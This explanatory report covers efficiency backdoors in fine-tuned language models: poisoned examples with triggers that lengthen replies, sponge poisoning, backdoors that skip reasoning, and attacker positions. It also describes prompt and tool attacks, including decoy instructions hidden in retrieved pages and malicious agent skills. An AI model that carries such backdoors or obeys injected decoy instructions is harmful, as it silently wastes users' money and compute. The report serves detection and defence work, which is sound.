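# Efficiency backdoors in fine-tuned language models: how they work, how to detect them and how to remove them

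## What generating text costs and how fine-tuning can change it

An efficiency backdoor is a hidden behaviour that makes a language model slower or more expensive to run whenever a particular feature, the trigger, appears in the prompt. An attacker plants it by slipping altered examples into the data used to fine-tune the model. The answers often stay correct, even though they take longer or cost more to generate. A few training examples can have this effect because of how a model generates text, and in particular how it stops.

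### Tokens and stopping

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are short pieces of text. Anthropic's *Pricing* puts a token at roughly four characters, or three quarters of an English word. Given a prompt, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software around it picks either the most likely one or a random one weighted by the probabilities. The software appends that token to the text and runs the model again, so a response of n tokens takes n runs. In *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models*, a survey of attacks that raise the cost of running a model, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) write each step as p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), the probability of the next token given the prompt x and everything generated so far.

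The loop ends when the software picks a special end-of-sequence token from the vocabulary, so n isn't fixed in advance. At every step the model gives this token some probability, which depends on the prompt. The model is likely to stop early if the prompt asks for a one-line answer, but the probability of stopping stays low for hundreds of tokens if it asks for an essay.

A response also ends when it reaches a length limit, even if it is unfinished. Commercial models have high limits. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a maximum of 128,000 output tokens, or nearly 100,000 words by Anthropic's rule of thumb. Customers can set a lower cap on each request, which limits how long a response can get. But almost any cap that leaves room for ordinary work will still allow a 500-token reply that should have taken 50.

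Before giving a final answer, reasoning models generate a reasoning trace, text with intermediate steps toward the answer that the user may never see. OpenAI hides the trace from customers who use its models through the API (the interface for programs) but bills it as output. A trace can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens per problem. If the model reaches the cap before finishing the trace, the customer pays for the prompt and the trace but receives no visible answer. The length of the visible reply is therefore a poor guide to cost, although OpenAI reports the number of reasoning tokens with each response.

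### Delay, energy and price

Reading a prompt uses the hardware quite differently from writing a response, as *The Cost of Context* (Ruf and Detyniecki, 2026) explains. In the prefill phase, the model processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel and stores intermediate results for them in a key-value cache. In the decode phase, it uses the cache to generate the response one token at a time. Prefill keeps the arithmetic units of the graphics processor (GPU) busy, but during decoding they are idle much of the time because the GPU has to load the model's weights and the cache from memory again for every token.

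Output tokens add far more delay than input tokens. Krupp, Calatrava-Nicolas and colleagues (2026), in *The Real Cost of Context*, sent prompts of 10,000 to 200,000 tokens to the model Mistral-Small-2603 through its developer's API, had it generate between 500 and 2,000 tokens, and fitted a formula to the response times. Every thousand output tokens added about 6.71 seconds, and every thousand input tokens about 0.018 seconds. The formula also includes the square of the input length, so very long prompts do add substantial delay. At 200,000 input tokens, it puts the time for reading the prompt at about 14 seconds, enough to generate some 1,600 tokens of response. But a trigger is usually a word or phrase that hardly lengthens the prompt, so output length is what matters here.

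The energy a model uses depends largely on how long it runs. *Seeing is Free, Speaking is Not* (2026), a study of models that handle both images and text on small devices, found that power draw was almost constant, so energy use was roughly proportional to running time, which depended mainly on the number of output tokens. On a pair of data-centre GPUs, Krupp and colleagues estimated that an output token used roughly 160 times as much energy as an input token, counting only the part of the input energy that grows in proportion to length. Ruf and Detyniecki measured a ratio of about 850 on two smaller models with well-optimised software and short prompts. Both figures come from hardware that served one request at a time, which makes the gap larger than it would be in a busy commercial service.

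Later tokens also tend to take more energy to generate than earlier ones, because each new token adds to the cache that the model must read to produce the next. *Towards Green AI* (2026) measured rising energy per token in code-writing models over outputs of up to 2,000 tokens, and *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (2026) derives the same pattern from the structure of the computation. Krupp and colleagues found that a straight line in output length fitted their data adequately. These findings probably don't conflict, because Krupp and colleagues used prompts of at least 10,000 tokens, so a further 2,000 barely enlarged the cache. Their formula does make each output token slower to generate as the prompt grows. Treating energy use as proportional to output length is reasonable for replies of ordinary size but gives an underestimate for very long ones.

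Commercial providers turn all this into a price per token. Leaving discounts aside,

running cost = (input tokens × input price) + (output tokens × output price).

OpenAI bills by this rule and charges a lower rate for cached input. Anthropic charges $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI charges $10 and $50 for GPT-6 Astra, so output is five times as expensive as input at both companies. Anthropic gives the example of a coding session that uses 50,000 input tokens and 15,000 output tokens on the older Claude Opus 5, which is priced at $5 and $25 per million. The input costs $0.25 and the output costs $0.375, so output accounts for 60% of the token bill even though it is less than a quarter of the tokens.

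Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost*, trace this premium to the time and energy of running the full model once per output token, together with a share of the hardware's purchase price. But then why five times, when the energy measurements run into the hundreds? Much of the answer is batching, the practice of generating responses to many requests side by side. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives the arithmetic for the simplest case. Take a model with N parameters that occupy S bytes, on a processor that reads B bytes and performs C operations per second. One decoding step for b requests at once then takes

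max(S/B, 2Nb/C) seconds,

where S/B is the time for reading the weights and 2Nb/C the time for the arithmetic. The number of requests does not affect the reading time, since one pass through the weights serves the whole batch. A model with 70 billion parameters at 16 bits each occupies 140 gigabytes. A lone request bears the cost of reading all 140 for every token, while a hundred requests share it. Input tokens gain less from batching because prefill already uses the arithmetic units well.

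An organisation that runs its own model doesn't pay per token, but longer responses still take more of its hardware time. A needlessly long response takes up a place in the batch and memory in the cache that other users' requests could have used.

### Fine-tuning, poisoning and backdoors

Supervised fine-tuning adapts a general model to a task by training it further on examples, each of which pairs a prompt with the desired response. Training adjusts the weights so as to reduce

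−[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)],

which is small when the model gives every token of the desired response a high probability. The last token, yₙ, is normally the end-of-sequence token. Each example therefore teaches the model where to stop as well as what to write: training lowers the probability of stopping at every position before the end and raises it at the end. Nobody has to specify a length. A model that someone fine-tunes on short replies will write short replies.

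Changing all of a model's weights takes a lot of memory, so many people train a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter instead. LoRA leaves an original weight matrix W unchanged, trains two thin matrices, U and V, and adds their product to W, giving W + UV. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix W holds about 16.8 million numbers, while thin matrices of rank 8 hold 65,536 in total. The adapter is therefore a small file that people can share separately from the model. It is still large enough to hold a backdoor. Li and colleagues used LoRA to plant theirs in four models of between 0.6 and 12 billion parameters.

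In data poisoning, an attacker corrupts training data so that the model behaves as the attacker wants. If the behaviour appears only when a trigger is present, it is a backdoor. Suppose an online shop fine-tunes a model on 10,000 customer questions and replies, and nearly all the replies are two sentences long. Some of the data comes from a public collection, to which an attacker has contributed 100 poisoned examples. Each pairs an ordinary question containing the word "kindly" with an accurate reply six paragraphs long. The word occurs nowhere else in the data. During fine-tuning, the model learns to stop after two sentences unless the question contains "kindly", because that word predicts exactly which replies are long. Afterwards, "Where is my parcel?" gets a two-sentence reply, while "Kindly tell me where my parcel is" gets six accurate paragraphs.

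The shop could easily miss this. If its test questions never include "kindly", every reply will be short and correct, and if a few do include it, those replies will still be correct. The shop can expose the backdoor by asking the same question with and without the word, then doing the same with a clean model fine-tuned on the 9,900 other examples. The clean model matters because some phrases, such as "in detail", lengthen a reply by their ordinary meaning. Li and colleagues used this control and found that the phrase they tested changed the length of a clean model's responses by less than 7%.

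The poisoning rate in the shop's data is 1%. Published rates depend on which examples the researchers count. Li and colleagues report a rate of 2%, but they count only the examples that ask for a brief summary. Each document in their data also supplies an example that asks for a long summary, so the rate over the whole dataset is 1%.

The attacker also doesn't have to type the trigger, since the shop's customers would enter it just by being polite. Li and colleagues point out that someone who wants a model to break its safety rules will enter the trigger deliberately, whereas other backdoors depend on honest users setting them off by accident.

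### More work per token, or more tokens

Zhang and colleagues write the cost of a response as the sum of the costs of its steps, c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ. An attacker can increase the cost of individual steps or the number of steps.

Attacks that increase the computation in a step usually do so by undoing an optimisation. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes processors that save energy by skipping calculations wherever an activation, an intermediate value inside the network, is zero. Sponge poisoning removes this saving by training the network to produce fewer zeros. Other networks vary the amount of computation with the input, for instance by skipping the later layers on easy inputs, and an attack can make every input take the longer path. These attacks work only if the system has such an optimisation, and ordinary GPU code generally does not skip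 zeros.

Increasing the number of decoding steps works as an attack on any model that generates text one token at a time, but early research on poisoning mostly targeted image networks. In the table of published attacks in *Energy-Latency Attacks* (Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2025), every attack that acts through training targets image networks, and all the attacks that multiply decoding steps use specially crafted inputs. Poisoning a language model so that it writes more combines the two approaches, using training to increase the number of decoding steps.

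Attacks that add computation to each step raise the time per token but not the number of tokens, so they would not show up in a log of token counts. Attacks that make the model generate extra tokens raise the count, while the time per token stays roughly the same. Under per-token pricing, the customer pays for extra tokens, but whoever runs the hardware bears the cost of extra computation per step.

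### Overthinking and unbounded drift

Zhang and colleagues divide excessive output by whether it is still on task and whether it is still heading for a normal stop. In overthinking, the text is redundant or over-elaborate, but it concerns the question and finishes with an end-of-sequence token. The shop's six true paragraphs are an example. In unbounded drift, the output is off task, no longer heading for a normal stop, or both. It typically loops until some limit cuts it off. The shop's reply would have been drift if it had repeated "Your parcel is on its way" until the server stopped it.

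Length alone does not distinguish overthinking from drift. A 30,000-token reasoning trace that works through every case and reaches an answer is overthinking, while a loop is drift even if a cap stops it after 2,000 tokens. An output can also shift from one to the other, as when a trace checks its result several times and then starts repeating the same check in the same words. Zhang and colleagues classify such cases by what mainly keeps the output going. They present the scheme as a conceptual aid that will not sort every case, especially in agent systems, where resource use can build up across tool calls and stored memory.

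Overthinking is the harder of the two to establish because it requires judging how much text is useful. Extra reasoning often helps. *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* reports that accuracy rose with the number of reasoning tokens allowed, but that beyond an intermediate number, accuracy per unit of energy fell by a factor of up to 3.14 across a fourfold range of allowances. How much reasoning is useful depends on what a correct answer is worth to the person paying. Comparing the same model's responses with and without the trigger is a more reliable way to detect a backdoor than using any fixed length threshold.

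Drift is easier to spot in the records because a response that reaches its token limit is marked as incomplete. The mark doesn't prove drift, since a sound reasoning trace can also reach a limit set too low. OpenAI advises new users of its reasoning models to reserve at least 25,000 tokens for the trace and the answer.

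## How an efficiency backdoor differs from one that changes what a model says

Most published backdoors in language models are behavioural, meaning that the trigger makes the model say or do something it otherwise would not. Li and colleagues list the usual aims. The trigger may flip the answer in a classification task, make the model comply with a request it should refuse, introduce a false statement or produce an irrelevant reply. It may also make the model follow the wrong instruction, such as judging a review's sentiment when the user asked for a summary. Someone who knows what the reply should have been can see that it is wrong. A reply that is only too long is harder to call wrong, which affects how researchers measure the backdoor, which tests catch it and who has a reason to plant it.

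### Wrong answers and long answers

Researchers can score a behavioural backdoor by counting wrong answers. In *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models*, Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024) added a neutral phrase to 5% of the positive film reviews in a training set, then fine-tuned a small model on the set to label reviews as positive or negative. Their attack success rate is the share of negative reviews that the model labels positive. With the phrase at the end of each review, the rate was 99.23%. A model fine-tuned without the poisoning mislabelled 9.87% of the negative reviews, so most of the errors came from the backdoor.

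Measuring an efficiency backdoor's success rate requires a length threshold, because a clean model's replies also vary in length from prompt to prompt and, with random sampling, between runs of the same prompt. *BadThink* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), an attack on reasoning models, counts a run as a success if the triggered reasoning trace is more than twice the clean median length. This threshold is a convention, and it can mislead in both directions. If 6% of a clean model's replies exceed it because some questions need a long answer, a suspect model that scores 9% may have a weak backdoor or none. A backdoor that made every reply 60% longer could score close to zero while adding 60% to the output charge for those replies. The success rate is therefore informative only alongside the clean model's rate at the same threshold and the average increase in length.

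When a test prompt contains the trigger, an accuracy or toxicity test can catch a behavioural backdoor because the reply is wrong or harmful. The same tests miss an overthinking backdoor, because its reply is correct and harmless. Gu and colleagues relate this to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's distinction between attacks on integrity, which change a system's output, and attacks on availability, which make the system less usable. They warn that a monitor that checks answer quality may miss an availability attack unless it also tracks signals such as timing, repetition or truncation.

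The two kinds of backdoor overlap, because unbounded drift wastes compute and also makes the reply useless. A quality test would catch it if the test triggered the backdoor. Overthinking could show up in the token counts if the tester saves them with the scores.

### Gibberish as "denial of service"

The phrase "denial of service" can obscure this difference. In ordinary computer security, it means making a service unavailable, often by flooding it with requests. In research on language models, it sometimes means endless output and sometimes output that is merely unreadable.

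The best-known example of the second use is *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered through the training data. Each poisoned document consisted of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred randomly chosen tokens. Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger when trained with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the tokens in the largest model's training data.

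Souly and colleagues measured success by perplexity, which for a text of n tokens is

exp(−(1/n)[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)]).

Perplexity is low when each token is easy to predict from the preceding ones and very high for random tokens. The researchers generated text from 300 test prompts with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. By the end of training, the rise exceeded 200. But because the formula divides by n, a longer output doesn't have higher perplexity just because it is longer. Fifty tokens of nonsense would count as a success, but six fluent, accurate paragraphs in place of two sentences probably would not, so this report classes the attack as a behavioural backdoor.

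The gibberish attack comes from *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), an earlier study in which 0.1% of the training data was poisoned. After alignment training, up to 100% of triggered prompts still led to gibberish, and without the trigger the models behaved like unpoisoned ones. Souly and colleagues chose the attack largely because they could measure it during pretraining, without first fine-tuning the model for a task.

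Souly and colleagues also found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data, which may be more relevant to efficiency backdoors than the gibberish result. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, and raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect. The same held for OpenAI's older GPT-3.5 Turbo. If length backdoors work the same way, the online shop's 100 poisoned examples would be about as effective among 100,000 examples as among 10,000, although the poisoning rate would fall from 1% to 0.1%. This is an extrapolation, because the experiments covered only gibberish, a switch from English to German and compliance with harmful requests. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more data.

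### A backdoor that makes a model skip its reasoning

An attack can also shorten a model's output so that it uses less compute. Reasoning models use special delimiter tokens to mark where the reasoning trace begins and ends. *To Think or Not to Think* (Zhu et al., 2025) showed that an attacker can exploit these tokens to make the model skip the trace. In the training-based version, called Breaking of Thought, the model learns to answer directly whenever the trigger appears.

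On the 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, the trigger cut the average output from 1,487 tokens to 18, about 1.2% of its usual length. Accuracy on Math-500, a set of competition-style problems, was 93.0% without the trigger and 25.0% with it. The same model without the backdoor scored 92.8%, so an accuracy test that didn't include the trigger would not have revealed the backdoor. The trigger reduced accuracy by 3.2% in relative terms on the easiest group of mathematics problems and by 82.7% on the hardest.

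The survey *Rethinking Reasoning* (2025) notes that such attacks reduce token use and computing costs. Because this one does harm through wrong answers rather than higher costs, it is a behavioural backdoor, and an accuracy test that happened to include the trigger would catch it. It still shows that, when comparing lengths, an inflation rate far below 100% is as suspicious as one far above it.

Like an efficiency backdoor, it is hard to find because it has no fixed sentence for the model to produce. Zhu and colleagues tested BAIT, a scanner that tries to recover the attacker's target output from a finished model, on 24 backdoored models, and it detected few of them. They attribute this to the backdoor removing the reasoning while preserving the meaning of the output. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the collapse in accuracy, but the lack of a target phrase would be enough to hinder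 such a scanner. An efficiency backdoor that produces long, accurate replies to many different questions would hinder it for the same reason. Fine-tuning on 50 clean examples also failed to remove the reasoning-removing backdoor.

On Marco-o1, another reasoning model, the attack worked best when about half the fine-tuning examples were poisoned. Few people who contribute to someone else's dataset could supply that many, but someone who trains and releases a whole model could. Zhu and colleagues suggest that attackers might present a backdoored model as an improved version of a popular one.

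### Who plants the backdoor and who pays

An attacker's position determines what they can change and which checks could catch them. The table lists three positions and who would most plausibly benefit from an attack at each.

| Attacker | Access | Who sends the trigger | Who pays | Who could gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data contributor | Some training examples, but not the weights or the training process | Usually honest users, by accident | Whoever pays for the model's output | A competitor of the victim |
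| Fine-tuning service, or an insider there | The customer's data, and possibly the training process and weights | Honest users, or the service if it handles their requests | The customer | The service, if it also hosts the model and bills per token |
| Publisher of a model or adapter | Everything before release, nothing after it | The attacker, as a user of the victim's service, or honest users | The developer who deploys the model | A competitor of that developer |

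Raghuram and colleagues point out that a company may let crowd workers write only the instructions, only the responses, or both. A worker who can edit only prompts cannot write a long reply, but could add the trigger to prompts that already have one. In the sentiment experiments, attacks that left the responses unaltered used more poisoned examples, usually 5% of one class, compared with 0.2% to 0.5% for attacks that changed them. A worker who writes only responses could give long answers to prompts that contain a certain common word. The published experiments did not test either tactic's effect on response length, but both tactics follow from the way fine-tuning associates words with stopping points.

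The label "data contributor" can also cover a much stronger attacker. *Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks on Large Language Models* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2024) applies it to someone who uploads an entire dataset to a commercial fine-tuning service and then releases the resulting model for others to use. This attacker cannot alter the weights directly but controls every example, so for someone deciding whether to trust the finished model, the attacker is closer to a publisher.

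A customer who uses a fine-tuning service can't find the backdoor by inspecting their own copy of the dataset. Liu and colleagues describe an insider who can alter a fraction of the training data but not the training procedure, and a service that is itself dishonest could do more. In either case the customer's copy stays clean, so the customer has to test the model that comes back.

The publisher has the most control. *BadReasoner* (Yi, Fei and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack in which the attacker uploads a backdoored reasoning model to Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and a developer builds a service on it. The attacker then sends prompts containing the trigger to that service, and the developer pays for the extra GPU time. Gao and colleagues add that a publisher can change the training objective as well as the data. Someone who publishes a LoRA adapter can do the same,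 if the victim loads it.

This plan depends on how the service charges. If it bills each user per token, an attacker who sends the trigger pays for the extra output. The attack makes more financial sense against services that are free or charge a flat fee. *OverThink* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) notes that chat applications commonly work this way, so the company running the application bears the cost of long reasoning. When honest users send the trigger by accident, either they or the company may pay for the extra output, depending on the pricing.

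The attacker's gain from an efficiency backdoor is less obvious than from many behavioural backdoors. A trigger that switches off refusals lets the attacker get forbidden answers, but a data contributor earns nothing directly from a longer reply to a stranger's question. *Chatter Attack* (Miao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the attacker could be a business competitor, a malicious user or an untrustworthy API proxy, which is an intermediary that passes customers' requests to a model. A proxy that charged by the token and knew the trigger could add it to every request to bill for more tokens. Of the three attackers in the table, a fine-tuning service that also sells the model's output has the most direct financial motive.

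None of the studies discussed in this section reports finding an efficiency backdoor outside an experiment. That is weak evidence that none exists, because the studies test attacks rather than search for incidents, and a victim could easily mistake a backdoor's effect for ordinary long-windedness. There is also little direct evidence that such attacks are practical. Souly and colleagues say that researchers have studied the feasibility of poisoning fine-tuning data less than that of poisoning the public web, and that their own experiments are not a complete attack.

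### Raising costs without planting anything

An attacker can also make a clean model use more computation by controlling part of its input. *An Engorgio Prompt Makes Large Language Model Babble On* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a search for prompts that make the model less likely to stop. The attacker needs a copy of the model's weights. The search adds up the probability of the end-of-sequence token at every position in the text and repeatedly adjusts the prompt to reduce the total. A second term favours text to which the model assigns high probability, so that the model's output is more likely to follow the text used in the search. On 13 open models, the resulting prompts made outputs roughly 2 to 13 times longer, often reaching more than 90% of the length limit.

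Miao and colleagues found a shorter target for the search. They look for a prefix that makes the model open with a phrase of self-doubt and keep returning to it as it reasons. They lengthened responses by up to 31.5 times with access to the weights, and by up to 18.5 times when they could only send queries to the model.

In both of these attacks, the attacker writes part of the prompt. Kumar and colleagues instead hide a decoy problem in material that an application retrieves, such as a web page, along with instructions to solve the problem without mentioning it in the answer. The user asks an ordinary question and gets a correct reply, but the model has also worked through the decoy. Reasoning tokens rose by up to 46 times on one set of questions. A Sudoku was a more effective decoy than problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, which people find harder. Across three models,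 the Sudoku took an average of 21,080 reasoning tokens, compared with 8,923 for the Olympiad problems.

Attackers can also target agents, which are models that carry out tasks by calling external tools, and make them generate far more text than a task needs. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Max Tokens*, built malicious tools that withhold their result until the agent has called them several times and written out a long sequence of numbers in each call. A limit of M tokens per call does not bound the total, because n calls can generate up to nM tokens. In the most extreme case, average output rose from 87 tokens to 57,255, a factor of 658. The agents still usually produced correct results. On one benchmark, Llama-3.3-70B completed the task through the long sequence of calls the attack intended for 96.2% of queries, compared with a 98.1% success rate using non-malicious tools.

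Zhou and colleagues ran their agents in a simulator. In *Clawdrain*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried a similar attack in a full installation of the agent software OpenClaw, with commercial models and real API bills. The malicious component was a skill, a package of instructions and code that users install to give an agent new abilities. It raised token use by 2 to 16 times. Some agents wrote a short script to produce the numbers instead of generating them token by token, which reduced the output tokens they used. The two studies also measure different things. The main ratios in *Clawdrain* count input tokens, and the baseline is much higher because in a real installation the model reads long system instructions even for a normal request.

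### What planting adds and what it requires

These prompt and tool attacks can match or exceed the increases that many backdoors produce, but a backdoor has other advantages for an attacker. A single ordinary word can trigger it, so there is no puzzle on a web page or malicious tool for a filter to find. Honest users can trigger it without the attacker being present. It also stays in the weights when someone copies the model, while an operator can stop the other attacks by blocking a page or uninstalling a skill.

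Yi and colleagues argue that a backdoor is also stealthier than an attack through the prompt, which introduces content unrelated to the user's request. Liu and colleagues call the decoy attack brittle and easy to neutralise. Both groups are arguing for their own attacks, and the evidence is more mixed than they suggest. Kumar and colleagues found it difficult to defend against decoys, and Zhou and colleagues report that standard prompt filters and output monitors rarely detected their malicious tools.

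Planting a backdoor also requires more from the attacker. They must get enough examples into the training data, or persuade someone to adopt their model, before they can know whether the attack works. The trigger must then appear in real prompts. Further training may also weaken the backdoor. In Souly and colleagues' language-switching experiments, continued training on clean data slowly reduced the attack's success. If the victim switches to an unrelated model, the backdoor is gone, whereas a decoy on a web page can keep affecting any model that reads it.

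An investigator who finds a request that uses an unusual amount of compute can replay it on a clean model to help tell these attacks apart. The replay should include the whole request, including retrieved pages and tool responses. A decoy or malicious tool will usually increase the clean model's compute use as well, whereas a planted trigger should have little effect on it. Prompts optimised against one model's weights are harder to classify, because they may not transfer to the clean model and so can look like planted triggers. The investigator should therefore also check that a suspected trigger works in other, ordinary prompts.

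## Slowing each computation step instead of adding tokens

Researchers first trained models to be inefficient using image classifiers, which output one label per image and so have no output length to increase. In *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning*, Cinà, Demontis and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers to do more arithmetic per image while still giving correct labels. Later studies added a trigger. Language models could be vulnerable in a similar way because several techniques that speed them up save work only on some inputs, but there is much less evidence for this.

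### Sponge poisoning

Sponge poisoning targets chips that save energy by skipping multiplications by zero. Zeros are common because many image networks use ReLU, which replaces every negative value with zero. Cinà and colleagues cite an earlier finding that, on average, 44% of a network's operations involve a zero, and that a chip built to skip them halved energy use. If nearly every activation is non-zero, such a chip can skip very few multiplications.

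In their scenario, a company sends its data to an outside firm for training and checks the accuracy of the model that comes back. An attacker at the firm trains normally on most of the dataset D, but subtracts an energy term from the loss on a small subset P. Training then minimises

Σ₍ₓ,ᵧ₎∈D L(x, y, w) − λ Σ₍ₓ,ᵧ₎∈P E(x, w),

where w stands for the weights, L is the ordinary loss for a wrong label, E estimates the number of non-zero activations, and λ sets the strength of the attack. Because of the minus sign, training increases E, while the ordinary loss keeps the labels right. The attacker changes the weight updates but leaves the images and labels alone, so someone who could only contribute data could not carry out this attack.

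The energy term adds up a²/(a² + σ) over all activations a, where σ is a small constant. This approximates the number of non-zero activations. An exact count can't guide training because it jumps from 0 to 1 and so provides no useful gradient. With σ = 0.0001, an activation of 0 contributes nothing, 0.01 contributes 0.5, 0.1 contributes 0.99 and 10 contributes almost exactly 1. Making a zero activation slightly non-zero therefore raises the total more than enlarging one that is already non-zero. Cinà and colleagues also tried an older measure based on the overall magnitude of the activations, but it mostly enlarged activations that were already non-zero, and energy use barely rose or even fell.

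The experiments used two networks, ResNet18 and VGG16, on photographs of objects, traffic signs and faces, with a simulator of a zero-skipping chip. The main measure was the energy ratio, which is the energy used with zero-skipping divided by the energy used without it. At the stronger settings, the poisoned networks used 1.22 to 1.57 times as much energy as clean ones, and accuracy changed by less than three percentage points. The largest increase was for VGG16 on faces, where the ratio rose from 0.627 to 0.984. Results were similar whether the attacker controlled 5% or 15% of the training examples.

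The ratio cannot exceed 1, so an attack of this kind could have raised that network's energy use by a factor of at most 1/0.627, or about 1.6. A buyer would still struggle to catch such an attack with a fixed limit on the ratio, because the clean networks' ratios ranged from 0.627 to 0.767 depending on architecture and data. An attacker who knows the limit can also reduce λ to stay below it.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023) tested the attack on real phones in *Energy-Latency Attacks to On-Device Neural Networks via Sponge Poisoning*. Their app classified images continuously for about half an hour. On a phone with the then-recent Snapdragon 8 Gen 1 chip, a clean network used 16% of the battery and the most strongly poisoned one used 21%. On the older Snapdragon 845, battery use rose from 16% to 18% or 19%, and the researchers drew no firm conclusion.

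Even the result on the newer chip is less clear than it looks. After a warm-up period, the poisoned network drew about 12% more power according to the battery's sensors, but it finished about 9% sooner. Multiplying power by running time gives only about 2% more energy.

### Repairing a sponge-poisoned model

Cinà and colleagues tried to reverse the attack by changing the minus sign in the loss to a plus and fine-tuning the poisoned network, so that training reduced the number of non-zero activations. For VGG16 on faces, the energy ratio fell from 0.984 to 0.555, below that of the clean network, and accuracy dropped by one percentage point. For VGG16 on traffic signs, the ratio fell only from 0.956 to 0.912, compared with 0.708 for a clean network, and accuracy dropped by about three percentage points.

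Brief fine-tuning left the networks less efficient or less accurate than clean ones, and fine-tuning for long enough took as much computing power as training a new network. The researchers concluded that a victim would do better to throw the model away. Their objection is mainly to the computing power required, which a customer who outsourced training for lack of it would not have, but an organisation with its own hardware could provide.

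Hasan, Zangoti and colleagues (2025) report a less demanding remedy in *Sponge Attacks on Sensing AI*. They poisoned small networks that recognise physical activities from motion-sensor data, then pruned them by removing 10% to 50% of their weights or neurons. Removing 10% of the neurons cut energy use and delay significantly while keeping accuracy comparable. Heavier pruning reduced accuracy, especially when it removed whole neurons.

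The savings do not show that pruning undid the poisoning specifically, because pruning also reduced the energy use of the clean networks. The tests ran on a desktop computer with an ordinary GPU, not on a wearable device or a zero-skipping chip, and the measuring software recorded some very small energy readings as zero. With 10% of the training data poisoned, accuracy fell significantly on both datasets, so a customer who checked accuracy might have rejected the model before pruning it. Gu and colleagues credit the study with reducing the energy overhead from about 4 times to 1.3 times, but those figures do not appear in the study's text.

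An attacker may also be able to make changes that pruning misses. Gu and colleagues describe SkipSponge, an attack that edits a finished network's biases, the constants added to its intermediate values. It raised energy use by 1.4% to 13.1% and survived a defence that combines pruning with fine-tuning, except when the defender adapted that defence to target the altered biases. Pruning may be worth trying on a small model, but the only way to tell whether it worked is to take measurements on the hardware that will run the model.

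### Adding a trigger

Sponge poisoning increases the computation needed for every input, so comparing the model with a clean one on ordinary inputs can reveal it. A version that acts only on inputs containing a trigger would pass that test, and Cinà and colleagues suggested one as future work. *Energy Backdoor Attack to Deep Neural Networks* (Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2025) describes such an attack on image classifiers. It trains the model to produce dense activations on images that carry a faint pattern and sparse activations on all others.

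They first trained the network to put images with the pattern into an extra class, which forced it to represent them differently from clean images. They then removed that class and fine-tuned the network to give images with the pattern their correct labels.

Across two networks and two datasets, the trigger raised the energy ratio by only 0.9 to 1.2 percentage points, for instance from 86.29% to 87.30%. Clean networks already had ratios of 81% to 87% in these tests, which left little room for an increase. Accuracy on triggered images was about 2 to 12 points lower than a clean network's accuracy on ordinary images, so an accuracy test that included the trigger might expose this backdoor more easily than an energy measurement.

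In *The Dark Side of Dynamic Routing Neural Networks*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) had already achieved a much larger effect by attacking a different optimisation. Their attack, EfficFrog, targets early-exit networks, which consist of a series of blocks, each followed by a small classifier. If a classifier's confidence in its best label passes a threshold, the network outputs that label and skips the remaining blocks.

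Training data shows which label an image should get, but not how much computation it should take. Chen and colleagues solved this by training the network to be unsure whenever the trigger is present. For a clean image x with label y, the loss is

L_clean = ℓ₁(F₁(x), y) + … + ℓ₁(F_N(x), y),

where Fᵢ(x) is the list of confidence scores from classifier i and ℓ₁ is the usual classification loss. For the same image with the trigger r added, it is

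L_adv = d₁ℓ₂(F₁(x ⊕ r), U) + … + d_{N−1}ℓ₂(F_{N−1}(x ⊕ r), U),

where U gives every label equal confidence and ℓ₂ measures the distance from it. Training minimises a weighted sum of the two losses. With ten labels, U gives each a confidence of 10%, which is below every exit threshold the researchers tested. The factor dᵢ is the share of the network that remains after classifier i, so training pushes hardest on the earliest exits. L_adv leaves out the last classifier, where the network has to stop anyway.

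The trigger is a small patch that the attacker optimises in advance to make the network's predictions uncertain. Chen and colleagues added it to 5%, 10% or 15% of the training examples for networks based on VGG19, MobileNet and ResNet56, using two image datasets. Triggered images then passed through an average of 2.9 to 4.6 blocks. With two ordinary behavioural backdoors, they passed through only 1.0 to 1.1 blocks on average, because the network's predictions were wrong but confident, which made it exit almost at once. EfficFrog hardly changed accuracy or computation on clean images.

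A poisoning rate of 5% was enough to produce 2.9 to 4.0 blocks. Optimising the patch helped but was not essential, since an unoptimised patch still produced 2.2 to 4.4 blocks across the poisoning rates. The attacker must control the whole training process, as a fine-tuning service or model publisher would.

### Does this carry over to language models?

Sponge poisoning probably carries over poorly to language models, because ordinary GPU code does not skip zeros and many current language models use smooth activation functions that rarely produce an exact zero. Earlier experiments with sponge examples, which are inputs crafted to waste energy, also suggest this. They raised the energy use and delay of language models by about 30 times, according to Gu and colleagues, but most of the increase came from processing and generating more tokens.

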